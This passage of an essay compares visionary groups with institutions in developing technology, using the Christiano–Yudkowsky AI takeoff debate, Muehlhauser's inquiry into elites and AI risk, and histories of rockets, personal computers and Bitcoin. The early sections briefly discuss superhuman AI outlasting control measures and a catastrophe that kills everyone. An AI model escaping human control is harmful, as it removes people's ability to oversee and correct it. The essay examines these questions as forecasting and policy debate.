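Christiano argued that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that the bigger the reward, the more people are already doing that work. In a crowded field, others have probably tried most of the easy ideas. A small team can still surprise everyone, but mostly in areas that few people have searched because there was little to gain. He counted the Wright brothers as an example. Their airplane had to become much better before it was important, and by then aviation was an industry. He thought the need for so much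 improvement was closely related to why so few people had been working on airplanes.

Yudkowsky's counterexamples included AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. Christiano conceded that a later version, AlphaZero, was probably about ten years ahead of the trend. But he said that hardly anyone had invested in Go programs before, and that DeepMind put far more engineering into the problem than any earlier team. AlphaGo also doesn't fit well as an example of a small group's success, because one of the world's richest companies paid for it.

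Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take much work, but said "much" might mean 20 or even 200 people, and he thought core research teams often don't scale well past 50. He argued that Christiano needed further assumptions to conclude that a large industry would be involved, such as that AGI would cost something like $100 billion, and that several parties would first spend $10 billion and get a lot of benefit from weaker versions.

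He argued at length against the idea of useful weaker versions, saying that something with 95% of the necessary ideas may have almost none of the effect. He pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the human brain design but have not got 10% of the way to the Moon, and that no one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

His model for self-improving AI was a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 generations less than one part in 20,000 is left. If the ratio is 1.001, the reaction grows almost 22,000-fold over the same number of generations. If AI behaves this way, an institution that judges the technology by its returns so far may see no reason to invest heavily until another team has crossed the threshold.

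Christiano also expected AI to speed up its own development eventually. But he thought an AI able to transform itself in two hours would come years after one that needed two years to do it. The slower system would already be enormously valuable, so it would attract a lot of investment, and any small team would be competing with a giant industry.

Much of this disagreement is about when history is a good guide. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that the first atomic bomb took a state to build because the physics required rare materials and a huge engineering project. Under different physics, he said, a lone scientist might have built it, and nobody in 1800 could have used the history of steam engines and telescopes to work out which was the case. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the historical record is still the right place to start. If one technology in 20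 had brought a sudden jump of this kind, he would give AI a 5% chance of doing the same. He would raise that estimate only if AI seemed to involve something comparable to entirely new physics, which he didn't think it did.

The record is also open to interpretation. A reader's comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, one of the transcripts of the exchange, contains a table of technologies in which aviation, cycling and cryptography plausibly made sudden jumps and ceramics probably did not. The table lists the jump in aviation as "big" and the Wright brothers as its source. But that jump was in what a machine could do, and the airplane's economic and military importance grew over the following decade, as Christiano would expect.

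Another reader objected that Christiano could explain away any small team's success by defining its field narrowly enough. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight in 1903, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. Christiano answered that a new method usually starts worse than the old one, and that in a large field people notice it and invest well before it surpasses the old one. A small team can still have the decisive idea, but it will soon have rich competitors or become a large team itself.

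Christiano predicted in 2021 that coding assistants would improve step by step and make programmers much faster well before superintelligence arrived. This has happened. It supports his account of the approach to superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who said he didn't know much about the period before the final stage.

### Whether elites would notice and cope

Christiano's argument assumes that powerful people can recognize a great opportunity in time. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser asked a similar question about a great danger, human-level AI. Muehlhauser, who at the time ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, wanted to know whether the world's elites, meaning its top decision-makers in government and business, would handle the creation of such AI well without special efforts by people already worried about it.

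He set out a hopeful argument, based on an outline by the researcher Carl Shulman, that AI will give visible warning, elites who see the warning will take safety measures, and those measures will be good enough. The evidence for visible warning was that performance in areas such as speech recognition and games had mostly improved smoothly, and that new concepts often need years of tweaking before they work. The evidence that elites would act was that governments had dealt effectively with the risk from asteroids. The measures might be good enough because leaders can use simple signs such as Nobel prizes to find the best experts, and early AIs might help to make later ones safe.

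The argument needs all three claims to be true. If each has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, there is a 73% chance that all three are. Muehlhauser was less optimistic. He put the chance of no visible warning at more than 10%, thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their safety measures to be insufficient. In *Elites and AI*, a follow-up that collected other people's opinions, he answered "probably not".

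The people he quoted disagreed largely about incentives. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was optimistic, partly because an AI catastrophe would threaten the powerful along with everyone else. He also pointed out that countries had used only two nuclear weapons, although more than 10,000 existed. Anna Salamon of MIRI observed that if Germany had built the atomic bomb first and taken over the world, somebody would have benefited, whereas nobody would benefit from an AI that kills everyone.

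The economist James Miller thought that the United States and China might race to develop AI even if both would prefer that both go slowly. If China goes slowly, the United States can win by hurrying, and if China hurries, the United States doesn't want to be left behind. Miller also compared investors in dangerous AI to people betting on a horse when the world will end if it loses. They should bet everything, because their money won't matter if the horse loses. Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme but didn't explain why.

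The cryptographer Wei Dai worried that elites would recognize the danger too late. Work on AI control might seem to go well for years, and the rush to slow down would begin only at the last minute. A commenter on Muehlhauser's question suggested that early success would create false confidence, because rewards, punishments, trade and laws may work on AIs of roughly human ability but fail on superhuman ones.

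Muehlhauser called his collection unrepresentative and weak evidence. History might provide better evidence, so MIRI asked Sinick to study how policy-makers had handled comparable events. According to *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), MIRI committed in advance to publishing the whole email exchange, which made it harder to bury an unwelcome result. But good comparisons were scarce. The eradication of smallpox was only somewhat similar to the invention of AGI, and the risk that solar storms pose to power grids was far too small to compare. Sinick looked only very briefly at the Cuban missile crisis and at the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

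Governments and large companies were arguing about AI in public well before anyone had built a superintelligence, so the claim that there would be visible warning looks more plausible now than it did to Muehlhauser. The claims about what elites would do once they noticed AI are harder to judge. An institution can take over a technology and still manage it badly, as the US government did with its airplane orders in 1917.

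### Where the views part

Supporters of visionary groups and supporters of institutions can agree that institutions usually end up paying. They still disagree on four points.

1. **Whether believers steer the institutions that fund them.** If an army pays for rockets and the enthusiasts get the spaceships they wanted, they have kept some of the lead. If they get only what the army wanted, they were suppliers. Bainbridge and his critics disagree about this in the case of spaceflight.
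2. **What the next step costs.** The believers in the example lose the lead because the next step costs $300 million. If it cost another $10 million, they might continue alone. Yudkowsky and Byrnes think that AGI could be cheap once someone has the right idea, and Christiano expects the decisive work to be expensive.
3. **Where breakthroughs come from on average.** Both sides have good stories, and the Wright brothers appear in several of them. To find out whether small groups or large organizations produce more of what matters, someone has to count, and decide what to count.
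4. **Whether early commitment survives growth.** A group that raises the money itself keeps its technology but may not keep its purpose. Michael Lewis tells a story of this kind in *The New New Thing*, about the computer maker Silicon Graphics. As the company grew from 200 employees to more than 6,000, professional managers displaced its visionary founder, Jim Clark. They were very good at selling the machines it already had, but in Lewis's opinion they could never have built the next ones.

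## Did the rocket societies steer the armies that paid for them?

In the 1920s and 1930s, clubs of people who hoped to travel to other planets built small liquid-fuel rockets. Armies then paid for far larger rockets as weapons, and rockets developed from those weapons put the first satellites and people into space. Bainbridge calls this a military detour. He argues that the leaders of the spaceflight movement, notably Wernher von Braun in Germany and Sergei Korolev in the Soviet Union, got governments to pay for spaceflight when only the enthusiasts wanted it. Other historians think the armies got the weapons they ordered and the enthusiasts were useful employees.

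Since both sides are explaining the same rockets, the most telling moments are those when the enthusiasts and their paymasters wanted different things.

### Three theorists and four countries

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a self-educated Russian schoolteacher, published the first mathematical treatment of spaceflight in 1903. His basic result relates a rocket's final speed to the speed of its exhaust and the share of its weight that is fuel:

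final speed = exhaust speed × ln(loaded mass ÷ empty mass)

Staying in orbit takes a speed of about 8 kilometers per second. With an exhaust speed of 1 kilometer per second, roughly that of a gunpowder rocket, the loaded rocket would have to weigh almost 3,000 times as much as the empty one, which nobody could build. At 3 kilometers per second, which liquid fuels can reach, the ratio falls to about 14. (Gravity and air resistance make the real figures worse.)

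Hermann Oberth, a German-speaking physicist from Romania, worked out much of this independently. *Breaking the Chains of Gravity* recounts that his examiners rejected his dissertation on the subject in 1922 because they regarded spaceflight as material for science fiction. He published it as a book the next year, and Winter (1983), in *Prelude to the Space Age*, considers it pivotal in starting an international movement. In October 1923, a Soviet newspaper story about Oberth and the American physicist Robert Goddard prompted Tsiolkovsky to republish his own work, as Siddiqi (2007) relates in *Making Spaceflight Modern*.

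Goddard was well ahead of the others in practical rocketry. On March 16, 1926, he flew the first liquid-fuel rocket. *The origins of liquid-fueled rockets* (Launius and Coopersmith, 2025) calls the three-second flight the "Kitty Hawk" event of space exploration. By 1935 he had a rocket more than 15 feet long, which he sent to the Smithsonian but, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Reaching Toward Space*, "hid it from history". Winter concludes that Goddard had very little technical influence because he refused to share his findings, although his 1919 paper did much to popularize the idea of a rocket to the Moon.

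The clubs shared more. Their size and achievements before the war were roughly as follows:

| Country | Members | Money | Best rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Over 1,000 around 1930 | Dues, gifts and free materials | About 4,900 feet up |
| Soviet Union | About 1,000 in a national network | A state-backed defense society, then the Red Army | About 4,500 feet up |
| United States | Under 700 | Mostly the members' own | About 400 feet up |
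| Britain | 250 just after the war | Very little | None, because the law forbade private tests |

*The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy, says that no rocket society between the wars had more than 700 members, but Winter reports that the German one had 870 in September 1929 and passed 1,000 soon afterwards.

That society, the Verein für Raumschiffahrt (VfR, or Society for Space Travel), began in a Breslau tavern in July 1927. The local court hesitated to register it, objecting that German had no such word as "space travel". About a fifth of the members were engineers. A manufacturer of aluminum and hats promised 500 marks a month for experiments. From 1930 the members tested rockets at an abandoned army depot in Berlin, which the city rented to them for about $4 a year. Rudolf Nebel, who ran the site, persuaded companies to give him metal, fuel and welding wire,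 and unemployed craftsmen worked there in return for free lodging. By May 1932 the group had made 87 flights and more than 270 ground tests.

Then the Depression ruined the donors, and membership fell below 300. In January 1933 Nebel signed a contract to launch a man in a rocket from the city of Magdeburg for 25,000 marks. The local promoter believed that humanity lives on the inside of a hollow sphere and that a rocket could prove it by hitting the other side. The best of the unmanned test rockets took off almost horizontally and landed 1,000 feet away. Nebel collected 3,200 marks, and the quarrel over the project helped break up the society. It seems unlikely that a club in this condition could have reached space by itself, however strongly its members believed in spaceflight.

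### The German Army's terms

The Army's rocket program began before its dealings with the VfR. Karl Becker, an artillery officer with an engineering doctorate, had contributed to a 1926 ballistics textbook that discussed Goddard and Oberth. By 1929 newspapers were full of stories about rocket-powered cars, and Becker ordered a study of what liquid-fuel rockets could do for the Army. The Treaty of Versailles, which restricted German armaments after the First World War, did not mention rockets.

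In December 1930 the Army approved about $50,000 a year for the work. Becker told Captain Walter Dornberger to develop a liquid-fuel rocket with a larger payload than any existing artillery shell and a longer range than any gun.

Becker, Dornberger and a colleague visited the Berlin test site in civilian clothes in the spring of 1932. They wanted measurements of thrust and fuel consumption but found few useful ones. Dornberger later remarked that trajectories to Venus had not interested them at all. They still agreed to pay 1,360 marks for a successful demonstration. That August the society's rocket rose about 100 feet, swerved and crashed in a forest.

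The Army was still willing to support serious work, but only in secret and on its own land. Nebel refused, but von Braun, a 20-year-old student whose knowledge had impressed Dornberger, accepted and started that autumn. The Army paid for his doctorate on liquid-fuel engines, which he finished in 1934.

The enthusiasts and the Army first clearly disagreed over secrecy, and the Army got its way. The Nazi government soon banned private rocket-building. Winter quotes a 1934 letter from the founder of the British Interplanetary Society, who had heard that the VfR's successor had turned down government money. The government wanted to own the results and keep them secret, and the German society's members knew it was after a weapon, but their refusal did not slow the Army.

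In 1937 the program moved to Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, where about 12,000 people worked at its height. Several VfR veterans joined von Braun there. Oberth came too, but German officials took so long to give him citizenship that the main design was practically complete when he arrived.

The result was the V-2, which stood nearly 47 feet high, had a range of 200 miles, and produced more than 450 times the thrust of the rocket that had crashed in the forest. On October 3, 1942, a V-2 climbed 56 miles. That day Dornberger announced the birth of the spaceship, but he also told his staff that their most urgent task was "the rapid perfecting of the rocket as a weapon". The program cost about 2 billion marks, or roughly $500 million at the time.

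Concentration-camp prisoners assembled most of the V-2s in tunnels near Nordhausen in central Germany, producing 600 to 700 a month from September 1944 to February 1945. About 20,000 people died in the camps attached to the tunnels, and historians attribute roughly half of those deaths to V-2 production. *The Province of All Mankind* gives 2,754 as the number of people killed by the rockets, but that is the usual figure for Britain alone. Including Belgium and other countries, the rockets killed about 5,000 people, around half the number who died producing them.

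Von Braun knew about the prisoners. He visited the tunnels, and in August 1944 he wrote that he had gone to the Buchenwald camp to look for skilled inmates. He had joined the Nazi party in 1937 and the SS in 1940. But he had no say over where the rockets fell and little control over his own safety. In March 1944 the Gestapo arrested him and two colleagues, partly for saying they would rather be building spaceships. The Gestapo released him after Dornberger insisted the program could not do without him.

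### Korolev and the Red Army

Soviet enthusiasts were close to the military from the beginning. Students at an air force academy founded the first active spaceflight society in Moscow in 1924. Siddiqi found that their aims included studying "the military application of the rocket", along with lectures, a bookstall and a film group. The state gave them hardly any material support. Fridrikh Tsander, the engineer who became the society's driving force, had earlier left his factory job to design a spaceplane and lived on donations from his former workmates.

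In 1931 Tsander and Korolev, a young aircraft designer, set up a rocket group in Moscow called GIRD. It belonged to a state-backed society that promoted aviation and civil defense. Its members joked that the initials stood for a group of engineers working for nothing. In August 1933 GIRD launched the country's first rocket to use liquid oxygen, which reached about 1,300 feet. By then General Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who oversaw the Red Army's armaments, was helping to pay for the work. That autumn the government merged GIRD with a military laboratory that had been developing powder rockets for years.

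Korolev learned to talk like his sponsors. His 1934 book, published by the military press, recommended guided missiles. In April 1935 he wrote to Yakov Perelman, a popular science writer, asking him to write less about other planets and more about engines. A journal had just told Korolev that it avoided rocketry because the subject was all "lunar fantasies", and he was trying to persuade people that rockets were "a defense and science". The letter supports Bainbridge's picture of a believer who tells his patrons what they want to hear. But Korolev also did what they wanted, spending much of the 1930s on an antiaircraft missile and a rocket-powered aircraft that led to a fighter.

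Korolev then nearly died because of his military patronage. In 1937 Stalin's regime executed Tukhachevsky on a false charge of spying for Germany, and anyone who had worked with him came under suspicion. The director of the merged rocket institute and his deputy died in the purge. The police arrested Korolev in 1938. He spent months in a Siberian labor camp and then designed aircraft and rocket engines as a prisoner until 1944.

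### Sputnik, Explorer and Apollo

After the war, both superpowers wanted missiles that could carry nuclear warheads between continents. Korolev led the design of the Soviet one, the R-7. It had to lift such a heavy warhead that it was also powerful enough to put a satellite into orbit.

In May 1954 Korolev sent the government a satellite proposal by Mikhail Tikhonravov, who had designed GIRD's 1933 rocket, and the government approved the idea in January 1956. When the planned satellite fell behind schedule, Korolev suggested launching a much simpler one first. The simpler satellite, Sputnik, went up on October 4, 1957, six weeks after the R-7's first successful long-range flight.

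Enthusiasts did steer the Soviet state. Its military had no pressing need for a satellite, but two veterans of a 1930s rocket club persuaded the government to launch one. However, the satellite was a small addition to a missile program that the government was paying for anyway.

Von Braun, whom the US Army had brought to America with about 120 colleagues, made much the same request in 1954, when he proposed launching a satellite on Army rockets, but the Eisenhower administration chose a Navy project instead. In September 1956 one of his rockets flew fast enough that a working final stage might have reached orbit, but he had orders to use a dummy. He got permission to launch a satellite only after Sputnik. Less than three months after he got it, on January 31, 1958, his team launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite.

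Sputnik also made the Moon politically useful. In April 1961 von Braun advised Vice President Lyndon Johnson that the United States had an excellent chance of landing a crew there before the Soviets, and President Kennedy announced that goal in May. In a recorded meeting the following year, Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space". He thought the spending made sense only as part of a contest with the Soviet Union. The Apollo program cost about $25 billion and put 12 men on the Moon. In 1969 von Braun presented a plan to send people to Mars in the early 1980s. The Nixon administration turned it down and approved the Space Shuttle, which could reach only low Earth orbit.

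### What the historians disagree about

Bainbridge's best evidence is the order of events and the motives of those involved. The theorists and clubs came before any large military program, and their members plainly weren't trying to build better weapons. In his 1976 book, which Michaud (1986) quotes, he traced the movement to "non-economic, impractical, personal, and primitive desires". Von Braun said he had joined the Army because it seemed "the only practical approach to space travel". The engineer John Lienhard goes further and says that the V-2s "weren't the fruit of military vision at all".

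Von Braun gave his explanations after the war, in America, where he had good reason to present himself as a would-be space traveler forced by circumstances to make weapons. But some of the evidence is older. He joined the VfR as a teenager, the Gestapo took his talk of spaceships seriously enough to arrest him, and Korolev's letter to Perelman dates from 1935. The enthusiasts probably meant what they said. Their sincerity explains why they took the Army's money, but it isn't evidence that they changed what the Army did with it.

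Michael Neufeld treats the Army's demand for a weapon as central. A review of his book *The Rocket and the Reich* credits Becker with persuading the Army to take up rockets. The dates support this view, since the Army had a budget, a specification and another contractor at work on an engine before it visited the VfR. Becker and Dornberger were gunners who hoped to outdo the giant gun that had shelled Paris in 1918, and they overestimated what a longer range would achieve. Their mistake can explain why the Army bought a weapon as poor as the V-2 without von Braun having misled it. Each V-2 carried about a ton of explosive and could be fired only once, whereas a bomber could carry more and come back.

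Lienhard's claim therefore goes too far, but in Neufeld's account the enthusiasts still played an important part. Becker's staff had learned about liquid-fuel rockets from Goddard's and Oberth's publications, and the Army's first outside contractor was making slow progress when von Braun arrived. Nobody can say how long the Army would have taken without him.

Walter McDougall emphasizes the technocratic state, meaning a government that pays for and directs technical change to serve its own ends. His evidence comes mainly from the Cold War, when the Soviet Union had such a system and the United States built up its own in response to Sputnik. Steven Dick (2008), then NASA's chief historian, recounts that McDougall once compared the opening of the Space Age to amphibians leaving the sea, but had withdrawn the comparison by 1997. Another historian in Dick's volume, Robert MacGregor, argues that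 Sputnik was no great break because Americans had already worked out how the state should manage science when they set up the Atomic Energy Commission. Neither correction does much to support Bainbridge's view. If the technocratic state was older than Sputnik, it had even more time to shape spaceflight.

Asif Siddiqi's work does not fully support either side. *The Red Rockets' Glare* (Siddiqi, 2010) argues that Sputnik came from popular enthusiasm as well as the state's demands, and that the enthusiasm often owed little to the state. Almost everyone since 1957 had accepted that Sputnik was a triumph of centralized science, according to a review in Humanities Underground (2011). Siddiqi's argument supports Bainbridge on where the idea came from. But the word "detour" suggests that the societies began on a peaceful road, and the students Siddiqi describes listed weapons among their aims in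 1924, before any army had offered them money. Siddiqi describes imagination and engineering as intertwined, and says some of the same people both promoted spaceflight and did secret work on rockets.

The enthusiasts got satellites and a Moon landing within the lifetimes of many who had joined the clubs, and very likely sooner than they could have managed without the armies' support. In exchange, they gave up publishing their results, choosing what to build, and having any say over its use.

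*The Province of All Mankind* describes a long tradition of writers who expected spaceflight to unite humanity and end war. In 1947 Val Cleaver of the British Interplanetary Society proposed an international authority to govern space technology, and urged his audience to resist its military use at every opportunity. The society had 2,500 members by 1953, but it had no rockets and no power over those who did. By then the US Army was testing a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead.

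The enthusiasts got their way when they wanted a cheap addition to a weapon, as with Sputnik, or when a government wanted the same thing for its own reasons, as with Apollo. They failed when they wanted to publish or to go to Mars. So Neufeld and McDougall are closer to the truth about who was in charge after the funding arrived. Bainbridge is right that people with odd motives came first, and Sputnik shows that they could sometimes still influence what happened and when.

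### SpaceX as a later test

When Bainbridge wrote his 2002 essay, launches were still too expensive for most purposes, and NASA had just cancelled the X-33, an experimental vehicle meant to lead to a cheaper launcher. He saw "little reason to expect" that better technology or stronger conventional motives would transform spaceflight in his readers' lifetimes, and thought only a new social movement might. He mentioned the Mars Society, which campaigns for human settlement of Mars, but expected it to do more for the movement's spirit than for its technology.

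In 2001 Elon Musk, who had made a fortune from internet companies, gave the Mars Society $100,000. He wanted to land a small greenhouse on Mars to revive public interest in going there, but found that even secondhand Russian missiles to launch it cost too much. So in 2002 he founded SpaceX to build cheaper rockets, with the long-term aim of settling Mars, and put in about $100 million of his own money. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the first two launches. The first three launches failed, and the fourth reached orbit in September 2008.

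By then NASA was already a major backer. Its main early contracts with SpaceX were these:

| Date | What NASA paid for | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | Developing a rocket and capsule to supply the International Space Station | $278 million, later $396 million |
| December 2008 | Twelve supply flights | $1.6 billion |
| September 2014 | A capsule and flights for astronauts | $2.6 billion |
| April 2021 | A lander to take astronauts to the Moon's surface | $2.9 billion |

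SpaceX developed its main rocket, the Falcon 9, for about $300 million. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing it by NASA's traditional methods would have cost about $4 billion.

In 2018, NASA engineer Harry Jones compared the cost of putting a kilogram into low orbit on different rockets. It had been about $54,500 on the Space Shuttle and $18,500 on a typical rocket between 1970 and 2000. At the Falcon 9's advertised price, it was $2,720. That is nearly a sevenfold drop from the typical rocket and a 20-fold drop from the Shuttle, which was unusually expensive and also carried a crew. Even the sevenfold figure somewhat overstates the drop, because Jones divided the standard price by the rocket's maximum load, and lifting that much means discarding a booster that SpaceX normally lands and reuses.

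Bainbridge was therefore wrong about technology, because launches became much cheaper without any exotic new material or fuel. The savings came mainly from cheaper manufacturing and, from 2017, the reuse of boosters. He was closer to right about motives. SpaceX, whose founder wanted to go to Mars, built a reusable booster, while Boeing and Lockheed Martin, the established American launch companies, did not, despite their decades of experience and a secure government customer.

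But NASA paid for conventional reasons, as it was about to retire the Shuttle and needed another way to supply the space station. It also funded a second company in 2006, Rocketplane Kistler, but ended the contract the next year after the company couldn't raise its share of the money. An enthusiast's company could easily fail even with a NASA contract, and SpaceX itself nearly ran out of money in 2008.

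SpaceX looks like another detour, with NASA in place of the Army, but on much better terms for the enthusiast. Von Braun's employer owned everything he built. NASA mostly bought services from SpaceX at a fixed price, so the company kept its rockets, its designs and any money left over. Musk also kept control of the company, so he could spend that money on Starship, a far larger rocket intended for Mars, without first persuading a government that going to Mars was worthwhile.

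Musk also has some say over how SpaceX's technology is used. In September 2022 Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea from Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, so that it could attack Russian warships, and Musk refused. Nobody at Peenemünde had the power to refuse a military request like that.

SpaceX therefore supports Bainbridge's view better than the V-2 does. It shows that believers can take an institution's money and keep their own purpose, at least if they own what they build. But SpaceX has not yet sent anyone to Mars, and it earns most of its money from internet service and launching satellites, the kind of ordinary business that Bainbridge thought would never take people there.

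## How the cost of the next step decides who continues

Rocket clubs could not afford to build a rocket that reached space, so their members had to find an army that would pay for one. The hobbyists who built the first personal computers needed less money and could borrow it or raise it from investors, and the unknown founder of Bitcoin needed almost none. But a few refugee physicists urged the American government to build the atomic bomb, which cost about $2 billion.

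### Personal computers

In 1966 Stephen Gray, an editor at an electronics trade magazine, founded the Amateur Computer Society for people who wanted to build a computer at home. The members had enough conviction, but hardly any of them succeeded, because they couldn't afford the parts. *From ACS to Altair* (2025), a history of the hobby, reports that the members who answered a survey had spent an average of two years and $650 on their projects, and that only two had a working machine. One of the two had reused the parts of an old power-plant control computer, and the other had really built a calculator.

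The microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip, changed this. Intel released its first in 1971, after a Japanese calculator company had ordered a set of chips. Government purchases had done much to build the chip industry. In 1962 the American military and space programs bought practically every integrated circuit made, at prices few other customers would have paid, and manufacturers learned to make chips cheaply partly by filling those orders. In its 1977 *Preliminary Confidential Offering Memorandum*, Apple told investors that new technology generally reaches consumers long after the military and industry have used it, and gave computers as an example.

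Ed Roberts ran MITS, a small company in Albuquerque that sold electronic kits. By 1974 large chip makers had ruined its calculator business, and the company was $300,000 in debt. A local banker lent Roberts another $65,000 to try a computer kit. Intel's new 8080 processor listed at $360, but Roberts got it for $75 by offering to buy in bulk. This let him sell the kit, the Altair 8800, for $395. At the full chip price, he would have had to charge about $680.

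The Altair had 256 bytes of memory, and owners entered programs by flipping switches. Nobody could do useful work on it. MITS needed to sell about 200 in a year to break even, and it received 1,000 orders in February 1975 alone.

On March 5, 1975, 32 people met in a California garage to talk about building computers. According to the Homebrew Computer Club's *Newsletter* (1975), six already had one working, and several others had ordered an Altair. One member held up a microprocessor, asked who could use it, and gave it away. Two years later the club had over 1,500 names on its mailing list, and a fair that two members organized drew 12,000 people, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Homebrew Computer Club*. The club regularly met in the auditorium of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a federally funded physics laboratory.

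Steve Wozniak, who had been at the club's first meeting, showed members his own design, the Apple-1, in 1976. A local shop ordered 50 at $500 each. To buy the parts, Steve Jobs sold his Volkswagen bus and Wozniak sold his programmable calculator (Computer History Museum, *Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak with the Apple-1 computer*). They also got credit from suppliers and borrowed $5,000 from a friend and his father. They had three months to repay the loan with $250 in interest (logjam, 2005, *Apple's $5000 Loan*).

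The next step was the Apple II, a finished product for people who did not want to solder. Bringing it to market took more money than two young men could raise by selling their belongings. In January 1977 Mike Markkula put in $250,000 for a third of the company. He had retired at 32 after making a fortune at Fairchild and Intel (Spicer, 2009, *Early Apple Business Documents*), so some of the chip industry's profits paid for the hobbyists' next step.

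By the end of September 1977, Apple had total revenues of $756,391 and had kept $48,882 in profit. It expected to need about $3 million for the following year. In a 1977 memo, Don Valentine of the investment firm Sequoia noted that $600,000 would buy 10% of the company, and called this a "very rich deal" (Tom's Hardware, *Sequoia Capital shares founder's 1977 memo for investing in Apple*, 2026). That price valued Apple at $6 million, eight times the value implied by Markkula's investment earlier that year. Apple's public sale of shares in December 1980 raised over $100 million.

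Apple could therefore grow in stages. Each step cost more than the founders had, but sales from the previous one made the money easier to raise. But Apple was unusually successful. *The Shaping of the Personal Computer* (Campbell-Kelly et al., 2014) argues that journalists have distorted this history by concentrating on a few supposed visionaries, notably Jobs and Bill Gates.

### IBM's entry and the hobbyists' ideals

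In 1980 IBM had 40% of the world computer market and no product to compete with the Apple II. It had the money to build one, and its managers had known since the early 1970s that falling prices would make a computer for one person practical, according to *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026). But IBM's first attempt started at $9,000, and a later one was still unfinished after two years because managers kept changing it to fit the company's other products. An internal study found that parts for a personal computer, bought through IBM's normal channels, would cost more than the machine's planned price. The next step was therefore more expensive for IBM than for a hobbyist, at least while IBM worked in its usual way.

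Bill Lowe, who managed IBM's work on small computers in Florida, told the company's leaders in July 1980 that its culture could not produce a personal computer and that it should sell another company's under its own name. The chief executive instead gave him a separate unit, free of the usual rules, and a year to deliver. Don Estridge, who soon took over the project, owned an Apple II and tinkered with it in the evenings. The team had just a dozen engineers, according to Living Computers' *IBM Personal Computer*. They bought most of the parts and the software from other companies, and published the technical details so that others could make accessories.

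The IBM PC went on sale in August 1981 and sold a million in three years, partly because it was well designed and partly because the IBM name reassured businesses that had not known which of many incompatible machines to buy. But IBM soon lost the control it had seemed to take over from enthusiasts. By March 1983 there were more than 20 close copies of its computer. Microsoft, which Gates and Paul Allen had founded in 1975 to sell software to Altair owners, had bought the PC's operating system from a small Seattle company for $50,000 and kept the right to sell it to IBM's competitors.

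Some hobbyists had hoped for more than a new industry. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) describes Californians who distrusted the large computers of companies and the military, and believed small, cheap ones could spread power more widely. One group put a public terminal in a Berkeley record store, where anyone could read messages for free or post one for a quarter. Fred Moore, who edited the Homebrew newsletter, tried to interest the club in helping disabled people and opposing nuclear weapons, but most members preferred to talk about hardware. *The Hobby Computer Culture* (2025) concludes that if personal computing had a politics, it was one of independence, not social justice.

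The hobbyists more or less got independence, as millions of people came to own a computer that no employer or government controlled. Their habit of sharing fared less well. Many of them copied Microsoft's first product, a version of the BASIC programming language, without paying. Allen and Gates had developed it on a Harvard computer funded by the Defense Department. Gates objected to the copying in an open letter in February 1976, but a change of business model settled the matter. *Microcomputers* (2025) recounts that Microsoft began charging manufacturers a flat fee, such as the $31,200 it got from MITS for one version, so the software came with the machine and users no longer had to decide whether to pay.

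The clubs also declined, as buyers came to expect help from shops instead of from one another. The most ambitious club, the Southern California Computer Society, had about 8,000 members. It fell apart in 1977 and 1978, after lawsuits over its magazine and a bulk order in which a swindler took thousands of dollars from members. Volunteers had spread knowledge well but could not run a large organization.

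### Bitcoin

The cypherpunks were programmers and activists who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography rather than laws. They started a mailing list in 1992, and electronic money was one of their main interests, because an ordinary electronic payment leaves a record with a bank. The cryptographer David Chaum already had a company, DigiCash, that offered private payments. But its system needed banks to issue the money, few joined, and the company went bankrupt in 1998. Several people then looked for a form of money that would not depend on any company.

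Bitcoin combined parts of their designs:

- **Hashcash**, which Adam Back proposed in 1997, was a defense against junk email. It used a hash function, a formula that turns any data into a number that looks random. Before sending a message, a computer had to keep trying numbers until the hash began with, say, 20 zeros in binary. That takes about a million tries on average (2²⁰), but the recipient can check the answer in one.
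- **b-money**, which Wei Dai described in 1998, let people create money by solving costly puzzles of this kind. Every participant would keep a record of who owned what. Dai did not fully work out how all the records would stay in agreement.
- **Bit gold**, which Nick Szabo devised around the same time, linked the puzzles in a chain, so that each solution became part of the next puzzle. A group of computers would vote on who owned each solution, but someone who controlled many of the computers could cheat.

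On October 31, 2008, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto sent a nine-page paper to a cryptography mailing list. Nakamoto's main addition was using computing work to decide which record counts. Users broadcast their payments, and computers called miners gather them into a block. Each miner then searches for a number that gives its block a sufficiently rare hash. The first to find one broadcasts the block and receives new bitcoins, and the others check the block and build on it. If two versions of the record exist, everyone follows the one with more work behind it. To reverse an old payment, a cheat would have to redo all the work since then faster than everyone else was adding to the record.

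The reward began at 50 bitcoins per block and halves every 210,000 blocks, which takes about four years. This sets a limit on the total:

210,000 × 50 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 210,000 × 100 = 21 million

Nakamoto started the Bitcoin network in January 2009. This took an ordinary computer, a website and, by Nakamoto's estimate, about a year and a half of programming. The next step cost Nakamoto almost nothing because miners bought their own machines and electricity, hoping that the coins they earned from the protocol would be worth something. At first the coins were worth very little, and in May 2010 a programmer paid 10,000 of them for two pizzas. Nakamoto stopped communicating in 2011, and the network continued without a founder, a budget or an office.

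Established institutions arrived later and changed who mines, trades and holds bitcoins. From 2013 specialized chips made home computers useless for mining, and companies filled warehouses with the new chips. Mt. Gox, the largest early exchange, started as a website for trading game cards and collapsed in 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of customers' bitcoins. Large Chicago exchanges began offering bitcoin futures in 2017. In January 2024 American regulators approved funds that hold bitcoins for ordinary investors, and by the end of 2025 these funds held more than a million bitcoins. One company, Strategy, had about 640,000 in October 2025, or 3% of all that can ever exist. The US government also announced a reserve that year, using bitcoins it had seized from criminals.

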